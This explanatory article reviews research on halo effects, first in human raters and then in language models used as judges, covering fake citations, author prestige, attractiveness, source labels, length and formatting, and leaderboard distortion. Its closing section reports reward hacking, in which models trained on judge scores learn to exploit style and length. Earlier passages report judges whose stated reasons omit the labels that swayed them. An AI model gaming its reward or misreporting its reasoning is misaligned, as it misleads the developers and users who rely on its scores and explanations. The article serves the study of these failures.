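# Halo effects in the judgments of large language models

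## What a halo effect is, and how language models came to be judges

A halo effect occurs when one favourable feature, or an overall impression, influences ratings of other qualities. Psychologists first described it in people who rate other people. For example, an officer who thinks well of a cadet tends to rate him higher on everything, including physique and intelligence. An unfavourable feature can lower ratings in the same way, which some writers call a horn effect. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now widely used to rate things, and their ratings also show halo effects.

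*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a sign of authority might sway a model that judges other models' work. An answer to the question of whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger wrongly picks 3.11 and cites page 143 of a made-up book, *Advanced Algorithms for Computational Mathematics: The Art Of Decimal-Comparison*. If a judge gave this answer 2 out of 10 for correctness without the citation and 5 out of 10 with it (these scores are invented), it would be raising the correctness score because the answer looked more scholarly, even though it was just as wrong.

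### The effect in human raters

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. He studied the scores that military superiors gave officers and cadets for qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reproduces some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the scores for intelligence correlated at .58 with those for leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores do not rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly.) When eight judges rated the same men, general ability for officer work correlated on average at .67 with flying ability, a far more specialised skill.

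Thorndike complained that the correlations in such ratings were "too high and too even". Fit men may be slightly cleverer on average, but hardly enough to explain a correlation of .51. It would also be odd for physique to correlate about equally with intelligence, leadership and character, as it did in three further raters' scores (.31, .39 and .28). The argument is good, though it depends on a sense of what the true correlations should be.

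Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, thought that correlations could not show that the effect exists, because people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. They also distinguished a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, a rater who likes somebody presumes good things about qualities he has not seen. In the strong form, the liking changes his rating of qualities he can see and could have assessed independently.

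To test for the strong form, they staged two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked French accent. In one he was warm and welcomed discussion in class. In the other he was cold and set weekly quizzes because otherwise "you can't trust them to do the reading". Each of 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan watched one version and then rated him. As intended, students liked the warm instructor more, rating him 5.48 for likability on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 for the cold one. But most students who saw the warm version also found his physical appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group found his accent appealing and half found it irritating, while nearly all of the second group found it irritating.

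He may have smiled more when he was playing the nice man, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions, which means the difference in the main experiment came from what he said. Silent tapes can't show whether his accent changed, so that part of the result depends on his having spoken the same way both times.

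The students were unaware of this effect. Most of those the experimenters asked denied that liking or disliking the man had affected their other ratings. Students who had seen the cold version tended to report the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

An experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall (1974) comes closer to what language models do, because its participants graded a text. Sixty male undergraduates graded an essay, some with a photograph of its supposed author attached. On a nine-point scale, a well-written essay averaged 6.7 with a photograph of an attractive woman, 5.9 with one of an unattractive woman, and 6.6 with no photograph. The gap was wider for a poor essay. Nisbett and Wilson did not consider this precisely a halo effect, because Landy and Sigall had varied a single attribute and measured the rating of a product, the essay, whereas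 their own experiment had varied the whole impression. Research on language models mostly uses the wider sense of the term, which covers both experiments.

### How a language model judges

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but there is no key for an essay or a piece of medical advice, and human graders are expensive. Language models therefore took over part of the rater's job. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the method, lists two main benefits, scale and explainability: a model can judge any number of answers and can give reasons for each verdict. It also reports that LLM judges agree well with humans, despite some biases. But a model's reasons may be wrong, as were the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's students gave for their ratings.

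An LLM judge is an ordinary large language model prompted to evaluate something. Ye and colleagues write the prompt as *P* = (*I*, *Q*, *R*), where *I* is the instruction, which specifies what to assess and the form of the reply, *Q* is the question put to the system under test, and *R* is the response. In scoring, the judge reads one response and returns a number, *y* = LLM(*I*, *Q*, *R*). In pairwise comparison, it reads two and returns a preference, *y* = LLM(*I*, *Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂).

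Ye and colleagues mostly use pairwise comparison, reasoning that context easily sways a score when the judge has no reference answer. But a pairwise test registers a halo effect only when it is big enough to change the judge's choice, so it can miss smaller ones. If a made-up citation lifts a bad answer from 2 to 5, the effect shows up in the score. It doesn't show up in a comparison with an answer worth 9, because the better answer wins either way.

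Many judges also work from a rubric, a list of criteria for assessing an answer. Each criterion is one quality, such as correctness or clarity, or one specific thing the answer should contain. The judge can assess all the criteria in one call (joint judging) or each criterion in its own call (separate judging). Separate judging takes more calls, but halo effects are a reason to use it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judging as its main method and cites Thorndike's 1920 paper in support.

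The verdicts have several uses. The most visible is in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes two that depend on rubrics: HealthBench, for which experts wrote the criteria for good medical answers, and ResearchRubrics, which has criteria specific to each task. Developers also use the verdicts as rewards in training. A model produces answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A halo in training affects what the model writes as well as how it ranks, because a judge that gives credit for references rewards the model for producing them, real or not. A third use is grading people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits language models that score essays and covers many of the questions psychologists used to ask about human examiners.

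### Two ways to look for a halo

The more direct method is an experiment like the one with the Belgian instructor. A researcher takes a response, adds or changes an irrelevant cue (one that should not affect the rating of the quality in question), and runs the judge again. Ye and colleagues write *y* for the verdict on the original prompt *P* and *ŷ* for the verdict on the altered prompt *P̂*, and they treat a difference between the two as a sign of bias. They have another language model write the alterations, such as inserting a fake citation or padding an answer.

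Two things can spoil the comparison. First, the alteration may change the answer's quality. A longer answer sometimes explains more and so deserves a better mark. Ye and colleagues try to prevent this with instructions to preserve the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning. Second, a judge may return different verdicts on an identical prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how often this happened by repeating the requests for a random tenth of its material, 106 items. A cue's effect on verdicts is meaningful only if it exceeds the variation from repeating the same prompt.

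The other method, Thorndike's, doesn't require altering the texts. It tests whether a judge's ratings on several criteria agree with one another more than the qualities themselves do. Its advantage is that nobody has to guess the source of the halo beforehand. An experiment with fake citations can only find a bias toward citations. But if a judge's scores for grammar, evidence and originality all rise and fall together when those qualities don't do so in the essays, the judge has a problem, whatever its source.

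Not every bias in a judge is a halo effect. Ye and colleagues list twelve biases, including a tendency to prefer the answer in a certain position. This one is not a halo effect, because an answer's position is not a merit that the judge could carry over to its other qualities. The biases that do fit the definition start from something that seems to count for or against the answer. This may be a fact about the author, such as the name of a famous model, a surface feature of the text, such as its length or references, or the judge's own verdict on another criterion.

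### When good qualities really do go together

Both methods have the same problem. Good qualities often occur together, so it may be reasonable for ratings of different qualities to agree, or for a judge to infer one quality from another.

In an invented example of a halo effect, two judges mark 100 answers for correctness and clarity. Half of the answers are correct. People who know a subject tend to write about it more clearly, so 35 of the correct answers are clear, compared with only 15 of the wrong ones. Judge A marks every answer accurately on both criteria. Judge B is accurate about clarity but lets it influence the mark for correctness. This judge marks 10 of the 15 clear but wrong answers as correct, and 10 of the 15 unclear but correct answers as wrong.

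| | Clear, marked correct | Clear, marked wrong | Unclear, marked correct | Unclear, marked wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | .40 |
| Judge B | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | .80 |

When each mark splits the answers in half, as here, the correlation is the share of answers on which the two marks agree minus the share on which they differ. For Judge A that is .70 − .30 = .40, none of it halo. For Judge B it is .90 − .10 = .80, of which half is real and half is halo. Someone who has only Judge B's marks cannot tell how much of the .80 is halo, because a flawless judge would give the same marks to a set of answers in which clarity and correctness really did correlate at .80.

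William Cooper, who studied ratings of job performance, worked on this problem in two 1981 papers. Researchers have since called the real correlation among the qualities true halo, and the excess over it halo error or illusory halo. Measuring the excess requires true scores, which are hard to get for people at work. In one study, Cooper used videotaped performances that had true scores. Experts had decided in advance how good each performance should be on each dimension, actors had played it accordingly, and other experts had checked the result. The pattern of correlations in ordinary raters' scores matched the true pattern at .89, and matched the raters' ideas of which dimensions resemble each other at .55. So these raters were mostly following what was on the tape. However, they rated it straight after watching, and raters who work from memory may rely more on their preconceptions.

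Later work gave less support to the idea that ratings follow reality. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, researchers showed people sets of videotapes that differed widely in how closely the real qualities went together. The ratings reflected these differences only a little, and only extreme differences produced reliable differences in the scores. This may be compatible with Cooper's .89, which concerns which qualities go together more than others, not how strongly they go together overall. A general impression that raised every correlation by the same amount would leave that pattern unchanged. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found that raters' general impressions influenced all the dimensions to a similar degree, however closely the dimensions were really related. That would also explain why Thorndike found the correlations "too even".

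*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) calls for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, because no one had managed to separate true halo from illusory halo. The same caution applies to language models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges' raw scores for different traits of an essay correlate at between .48 and .79, but pupils who organise an essay well usually also spell well. The audit therefore doesn't treat these correlations as evidence of halo on their own. It relies on the residual halo, which is what remains after a statistical model has removed the effects of the essay's quality and the judge's severity.

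Experiments with irrelevant cues avoid the arithmetic, but they still leave open whether a judge is wrong to use such cues. In the invented example, somebody who could not check the answers and passed only the clear ones would be right 70 times out of 100. Clarity is evidence of correctness there, and a citation may well be evidence too if most people who cite a book have opened it. A judge that cannot check an obscure point of history could therefore be sensible to give some credit for a citation. This stops being sensible once writers, or models in training, learn that citations raise their scores and add them without the knowledge that used to come with them.

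Nisbett and Wilson's strong form of the halo effect offers a way to tell the cases apart. Their students could see the instructor's face, so they did not need his opinions on quizzes to decide whether they liked his appearance. Likewise, a judge that can work out that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 does not need a book on the subject, and it shows a halo effect if the book still changes its score for correctness.

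## Irrelevant facts about a person, a product or an author

A halo can come from a fact outside the thing being judged, such as who wrote an answer or who is wearing a necklace. Researchers can change such a fact without accidentally making the thing itself better or worse, but it is harder for them to be sure that the fact is irrelevant.

### A halo test for 20 models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 biases, using invented business decisions. Their halo test consists of two prompts, which they send in separate calls. The control prompt describes an asset and asks the model to rate one of its attributes on a seven-point scale. The treatment prompt also describes a different attribute of the asset, in either good or bad terms. If the rating rises after the good description or falls after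 the bad one, the model shows a halo effect. Its size is

*m* = *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂)

where *a*₁ is the control rating, *a*₂ is the treatment rating, and *k* is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the direction of the halo positive.

Suppose a model rates a supplier 4 for punctuality, but 6 when the prompt adds that the supplier's packaging is beautiful. Then (4 − 6)/6 = −0.33, and multiplying by *k* = −1 gives 0.33. If the prompt instead calls the packaging ugly and the rating falls from 4 to 2, the result is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. Both changes are two points, but the fall gets a higher score because the formula divides by the larger of the two ratings, which is 4 for the fall and 6 for the rise. An average of these scores therefore can't be converted back into points on the scale.

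Across the 20 models, each given 1,000 halo tests, the mean score was 0.34, making the halo effect the sixth largest of the 30 biases. Choosing answers at random scored −0.02, close to the expected zero. Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B scored highest, at 0.53. Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B scored lowest, at 0.14, but it failed to choose an answer in a third of all the bias tests. Size made almost no difference among the Llama 3.1 models, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.39 and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 0.40. All the versions tested date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models.

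The test also depends on the two attributes being independent, and they are probably not independent in every case. GPT-4o wrote the details of each case, and Malberg and colleagues checked only ten of the halo cases by hand. Few qualities of a business are wholly unrelated. For example, a supplier with well-trained staff probably delivers on time more often, so a model that raises its rating for punctuality after reading about the staff is making a sensible guess. This would be at most the weak form of the effect that Nisbett and Wilson described. Some of the 0.34 may therefore reflect reasonable inference.

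### Famous names and prestigious employers

Newer models also respond to fame, though the effect can be small. In one experiment in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models rated job applicants for leadership from profiles that contained very little information. Giving an applicant the full name of a prominent public figure raised the rating by 0.22 points from GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sharing only the first name or the surname had no reliable effect, so the models were probably drawing on what they knew about the famous person rather than reacting to the sound of the name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost every applicant a 5, the middle of the scale, so its ratings could not reveal a halo effect.

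An endorsement had a larger effect in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as the backer of a business model, instead of an unknown person, shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. The paper calls this a halo effect. However, an experienced investor's support is some evidence that a business is sound, so the endorsement isn't clearly irrelevant.

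Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested prestige in three invented court cases:

- In a discrimination suit, the employer was either an ordinary company or a prestigious one, and the model set the compensation.
- In an embezzlement case, either a doctor or a receptionist had stolen from patients, and the model set the prison sentence.
- In a case that could end in a death sentence, an expert from either Yale or Ohio State testified that the defendant was mentally fit to stand trial. The model rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10.

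Liu averaged up to ten valid answers per prompt and compared the results with earlier research on people.

| | Compensation, prestigious ÷ ordinary company | Sentence in years, doctor − receptionist | Death-sentence rating, Ohio State − Yale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 1.98 | +0.17 | +0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.57 | −0.05 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.11 | +1.07 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.02 | no valid answer | no valid answer |
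| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.07 | −0.27 | +0.1 |
| People | 3.00 | +0.67 | +1.5 |

Liu concludes that the models mostly show a weaker halo effect than people do. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from different cases and the models were given only one case of each kind. Answers to the same prompt also varied widely. Gemini's awards, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

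It is also doubtful that these are halo effects. The prestigious company fared worse than the ordinary one, but that may be reasonable, since it takes a larger award to deter a richer company. Likewise, a doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust than a receptionist does. In the death-sentence case, a more convincing witness to the defendant's fitness should, if anything, make a death sentence more likely, but Liu counts a lower rating with the Yale witness as the halo effect. The company case shows that a defendant's status can change the outcome, but it isn't evidence that prestige makes the models more favourable.

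### Clothes and faces

Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, asked language models to price a gold-coloured chain necklace that had cost $2.43 online. One photograph showed it on a woman in a tailored blazer, in front of a wood-panelled wall. In others, she wore it at a party, or in a recycling yard with a flannel shirt and a backwards cap. The last showed only the necklace, lying flat. Each model saw each photograph in about ten separate sessions.

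All four models that reliably answered questions about the pictures priced the necklace higher when it was worn with the blazer than when it was shown alone. Claude Fable 5's price was 3.3 times as high, Kimi K3's 2.3 times, GPT-5.6's 2.0 times and Grok 4.5's 1.9 times. Kimi, for example, priced the necklace at $104 with the blazer, $46 lying flat and $29 in the recycling yard. But smarter clothes did not always mean a higher price. GPT-5.6 gave its highest price, $129, for the party picture. Grok's prices for the blazer and the yard did not differ reliably, so the presence of a person seems to have affected its prices more than the outfit did.

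Even the prices for the necklace alone were 8 to 19 times what it had cost. This markup is not a halo effect, because no one was wearing the necklace. Lee therefore uses the price given for the flat photograph as the baseline, rather than the purchase price. Against the purchase price, Kimi's price with the blazer would look like a 43-fold effect of the outfit, but the outfit and setting account for a factor of 2.3.

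These prices could be defensible, because a photograph doesn't show what a chain is made of, and people in tailored blazers may well wear more expensive jewellery on average. But Lee also ran a version in which the prompt told the models to disregard clothing and setting. The ratio between the blazer and yard prices fell from 3.3 to 2.6 for Claude and did not change detectably for the others. A model that still uses the outfit after being told to ignore it is making a mistake, even if the outfit is useful evidence.

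The effect also appeared when Lee described the scenes in words instead of showing pictures. All six models in the study priced the necklace 2.2 to 3.9 times higher in the blazer scene than in the yard scene. The descriptions also gave the woman different earrings, which may have contributed to the difference. The photographs have a similar problem, because the clothes, lighting and background all changed together. The study used only one necklace and one wearer, so the exact ratios are unlikely to carry over to other objects.

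*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, changed only the face. It used photographs of 462 people and a second version of each made with a beauty filter. Human raters found 96% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. Seven fairly small open models then answered questions about each picture by choosing one of two options, such as confident or insecure.

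In 33 pairs of traits, one trait was good and the other bad. The filter significantly changed the models' answers for an average of 92.6% of these pairs, nearly always in favour of the good trait. The share was similar (91.1%) when the models chose between jobs in which looks matter, such as model and makeup artist.

These percentages show the share of questions on which Gulati and colleagues could detect an effect, not how large it was. With 462 pairs of pictures, they could detect quite small shifts. The format also helps reveal slight preferences, because a neutral face gives almost no evidence of whether a person is trustworthy and the models could not decline to answer. The study is good evidence that the attractiveness halo is widespread in such models and nearly always favours attractive people, but it doesn't show that a filter would often change a decision also based on other information.

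### Labels on answers

A flattering statement about where an answer came from could sway an LLM judge, even though it is irrelevant to the answer's quality. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After the texts, the prompt gave an invented label for each one. In some runs, the label said the text came from a human expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. In others, it said the text dated from 1950 or 2025.

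The researchers then swapped the two labels and ran the judges again. When the first answer to a factual question carried the expert label and the second came from an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time. With the labels reversed, it chose the first answer 44% of the time, a shift of 18 percentage points. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled new and 42% when it was labeled old, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift for dates was 16 points. These figures can understate how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some of the smaller shifts, of 3 to 7 points, rest on only a few of the 100 pairs.

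A judge has some reason to consider the author or date of a factual answer. An expert is more likely to be right about things the judge can't check, and an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. These reasons don't apply to stories, because everything that makes a story good is on the page. Yet the preference for a human label over a language-model label was stronger for stories (16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini) than for factual answers (4 and 6 points). This looks like the strong form of the halo effect, because the label changed the verdict even though the judge had the whole story.

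The prompt also asked the judges to briefly explain each choice. Their explanations praised qualities such as clarity or completeness and never mentioned the labels.

A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found that some judges do mention the labels. It tested six models and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Qwen3-235B mentioned the education label in 76% of its explanations for factual answers, and Gemma 3 27B did so in 58%. For stories, Qwen mentioned it in only 13%, although its preference for the "educated" author was 74 points, the largest in the study, compared with 8 points for GPT-4o. Mentioning a label did not prevent bias either, since Qwen and Gemma often referred to the dates of factual answers and still showed shifts of more than 30 points. Checking a judge only by reading its explanations would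 therefore miss many of these effects.

Labels for gender and ethnicity, by contrast, moved verdicts by at most 8 points and in no consistent direction. Developers have worked to remove demographic biases from their models, which may be why these labels matter less than status.

### Authors and universities in peer review

Some scientific reviewers see the author's name and university, and language models now help to write reviews. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They attributed each paper in turn to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, without changing the text.

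All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, but most comparisons ended in a tie. For papers that the conference had accepted, GPT-4o mini gave the higher score to the stronger university in 15.3% of comparisons and to the weaker one in 6.2%. Papers also received higher ratings more often when their author was a senior researcher instead of an undergraduate, or had 100 publications in leading venues instead of none. Some reviews openly used the affiliation as evidence, for example "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

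The final score is a whole number from 1 to 10, so it can hide a slight preference. For the seven open models, the researchers also calculated a soft rating, which is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model gives a probability of 60% to a 6 and 40% to a 7, its final score is 6 and its soft rating is 6.4. If a better university changed the probabilities to 55% and 45%, the final score would still be 6, but the soft rating would rise to 6.45.

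With soft ratings, Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. With final scores, the figures were only 4.3% and 1.5%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues think that training may have hidden the bias without removing it. But even a lead of 0.01 counts as a win, so the result shows a consistent preference, not necessarily a large one. Acceptance decisions are a better measure of its practical effect. QwQ 32B would have accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers when they carried a strong university's name and 17.5% when they carried a weak one's.

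Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, measured the effect more precisely, but only in GPT-4o-mini. They collected 402,500 responses about ten published papers, which they attributed to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious universities nearby. A less prestigious university lowered the quality score by about 1% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the rate of reviewer recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely statistically significant difference. However, the papers were all good enough for a leading journal, and prestige could matter more for borderline papers.

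These effects are small next to one found in people. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues with a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 65.4% of those who saw only the other name and 48.2% of those who saw neither. The studies of models used different papers and names, so this doesn't prove that models are fairer. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' own experiment with economics papers, all four models they tested favoured authors from prominent institutions such as MIT.

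A university's reputation might be evidence about parts of a real submission that a reviewer can't check, such as how carefully the authors collected their data. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, the university's name carried no information about the text, which was identical in every case, and they argue that taking the name into account was therefore a bias. But the model wasn't told that the names had been assigned at random. A better argument for calling it a bias is that the model's associations with prestige are inaccurate. When Howell and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, write CVs for the same invented authors, it gave tenure far more often to those at prestigious universities, although in reality tenure is more common at universities that do less research.

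The simplest remedy, recommended by Howell and colleagues and by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, is to hide the author's identity from the judge. This is easier with a model than with human reviewers, because a model receives only what is in the prompt. It should also be more reliable than telling the model to ignore the name. For a benchmark, it only requires deleting the labels. Well-known work is harder to disguise. GPT-4o-mini could name the real authors of six of the ten papers, because the titles and names had been in its training data, so Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts as well.

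## Length, style and citations in the text being judged

Length, formatting and references are harder to hide from a judge than an author's name, because they are part of the answer and sometimes make it better.

### Rewriting answers to test a judge

In one example from Ye and colleagues, two answers correctly give the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1) as (−3)(−2) + (5)(1) = 11. Answer A sets out the method in standard notation, while answer B refers to "top numbers" and "bottom numbers". Ye and colleagues consider A the better answer. To test for verbosity bias, they have a second language model make B longer without improving it. To test for authority bias, they have it add an invented book citation to B. An unbiased judge should choose A every time.

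Their framework, CALM, summarises the results as a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the pair is altered:

RR = (1/|*D*|) Σ 𝕀(*y*ᵢ = *ŷ*ᵢ)

Here *D* is the set of test pairs, *y*ᵢ is the verdict on original pair *i* and *ŷ*ᵢ is the verdict on its altered version. 𝕀 is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. For comparison, Ye and colleagues also calculate a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that match when the unaltered prompt is repeated.

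| Judge | Same verdict after padding | Same verdict on repeating that kind of question | Same verdict after fake citation | Same verdict on repeating that kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 99.8% | 66.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 99.0% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 99.8% | 78.7% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 97.0% | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.2% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 91.5% |
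| Qwen2 72B | 88.4% | 99.4% | 77.9% | 90.4% |

Fake citations seem to do much more harm than padding, but the difference comes partly from the questions. The padding test uses maths and science questions for which one answer is clearly better, while the citation test uses pairs of answers closer in quality, so its verdicts are less stable even without a fake citation. GPT-4 Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when a fake citation was added, close to the 85.6% it kept when nothing changed. ChatGPT's drop from 90.6% to 66.2% is far too large to be this kind of noise.

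The robustness rate doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. Some judges turned against very long answers, and the rate counts that the same as a preference for them. An invented web address influenced verdicts less than an invented book or quotation. Ye and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which fabricated citations made models' judgments less accurate.

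### Newer judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, use a measure that does show the direction. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases and starts from pairs of answers that people have compared. For style biases, a language model rewrites both answers, removing the cue from the better one and adding it to the worse one. The researchers keep a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picks the better answer.

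Zhou and colleagues report the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right without the cue and then gets 20 of those 80 wrong with it, its score is 25%. Pairs it got wrong from the start don't count, because they want to separate bias from ordinary error, such as missing a mistake in a calculation.

Among the 18 judges tested, fake authority rarely overturned correct verdicts by the strongest general-purpose models. It overturned 3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 6% of o4-mini's, compared with 28% of those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Length and attractive formatting had larger effects on the two stronger models. Length overturned 11% of Claude's correct verdicts and 31% of o4-mini's, while formatting overturned 22% of Claude's and 14% of o4-mini's.

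Some small models trained specifically as judges did much worse. Auto-J 13B lost 74% of its correct verdicts because of length and 62% because of formatting, and Prometheus 7B lost 63% because of fake authority. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such training encourages models to rely on superficial features.

The lowest figures may be partly noise, because the measure doesn't account for verdicts that would have changed anyway. The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro probably lowers the figures, since it removes any pair in which the cue fooled Gemini. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models resist these cues.

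### When length and style are real merits

A judge may have good reason to reward length and formatting. Headings or bullet points can make instructions easier to follow, and even an answer that a model has padded on purpose may be clearer than the original.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used two sets of answer pairs to separate padding from substance. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded one answer without adding facts. Another 25 pairs each had a full answer of about 485 words and a copy cut to about 182 words. A judge that favors length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that assesses content would choose the full answer over the cut one but give no extra credit for padding.

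Soumik also compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. In the table, the scores for padding and Markdown are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

| Judge | Preference for longer answer, padding pairs | Chose full answer over cut one | Preference for Markdown |
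|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, but Llama and the two Gemini models also preferred longer answers that added nothing. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer, so verbosity bias is not a general property of LLM judges. The test has a flaw, though, because in 16 of the 50 padding pairs the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored the pairs by actual length, so the answer counted as longer wasn't always the padded one.

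The preference for Markdown was larger, and it is harder to tell whether it was justified. It was strongest for maths and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, as one would expect if the judges were responding to readability. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 texts. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the texts, so neither version was clearly better to read. Two readers are very few, but the result suggests that most of the judges gave formatting more credit than people would.

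Computer code allows a cleaner test, because a program either solves the task or doesn't. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected a correct and an incorrect solution to 200 problems in each of five programming languages. They replaced the variable names with strings of 24 random letters, which makes a program harder for people to read but doesn't affect whether it works. Yet the share of wrong Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted as correct rose from 37% to 48%. The share of correct ones it accepted also rose, from 80% to 84%.

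Adding functions that the program never used had a similar effect if there were enough of them. With eight, Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong programs. A single unused function had no consistent effect across models and languages, perhaps because it also made the code look muddled. Moon and colleagues guess that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. Whatever the cause, the effect can't reflect real merits, since random letters and unused functions can't make a wrong program right.

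### Effects on leaderboards

These biases matter most when they change which models come out on top. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older version of GPT-4. They changed the prompt so that the judge also stated a preference on five criteria. Across the models on the leaderboard, the correlations with the overall score, averaged over four judges, were:

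| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | .999 |
| Completeness | .963 |
| Correctness | .881 |
| Safety | .727 |
| Conciseness | .114 |

The .999 does not by itself show that the judge's preference on style shaped its overall preference. Models that write well may also be better in other ways, and the judge gave both preferences in the same reply, so either could have influenced the other.

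Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their top-scoring model and changed one important fact in each, for example by turning a rule that always holds into one that never does. This lowered the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with an instruction not to change the facts, lowered it by 96%. Compressing them as much as possible lowered it by 63%.

Sarcasm affects a whole answer, while the error affects only one fact, so the alterations are not equally severe. The judge, GPT-4o mini, may also have missed many of the errors, which would show a lack of knowledge rather than a halo effect. Either way, a developer in 2024 could raise a score much more by getting the tone right than by checking facts.

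Feuer and colleagues also compared the rankings of eight leading models on several leaderboards. Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at .40 with HELM, a set of tests with known right answers, and at .81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But Chatbot Arena correlated at only .68 with HELM. Some of the gap between LLM judges and factual tests therefore reflects people's preferences, which may reasonably include things that an exam doesn't measure.

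### Effects on models in training

A model trained with a judge's verdicts as rewards can learn to exploit the judge's preferences instead of doing the task better. Researchers call this reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

Feuer and colleagues found signs of it in three models that had gone through an extra stage of training on preferred answers. The clearest case was Magpie, whose Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8 on SOS-Bench, a set of tests with right answers that Feuer and colleagues assembled. The other two models also gained on Arena-Hard-Auto and scored slightly lower on world knowledge. But Magpie's safety score rose by 5 points, so the training improved more than its style.

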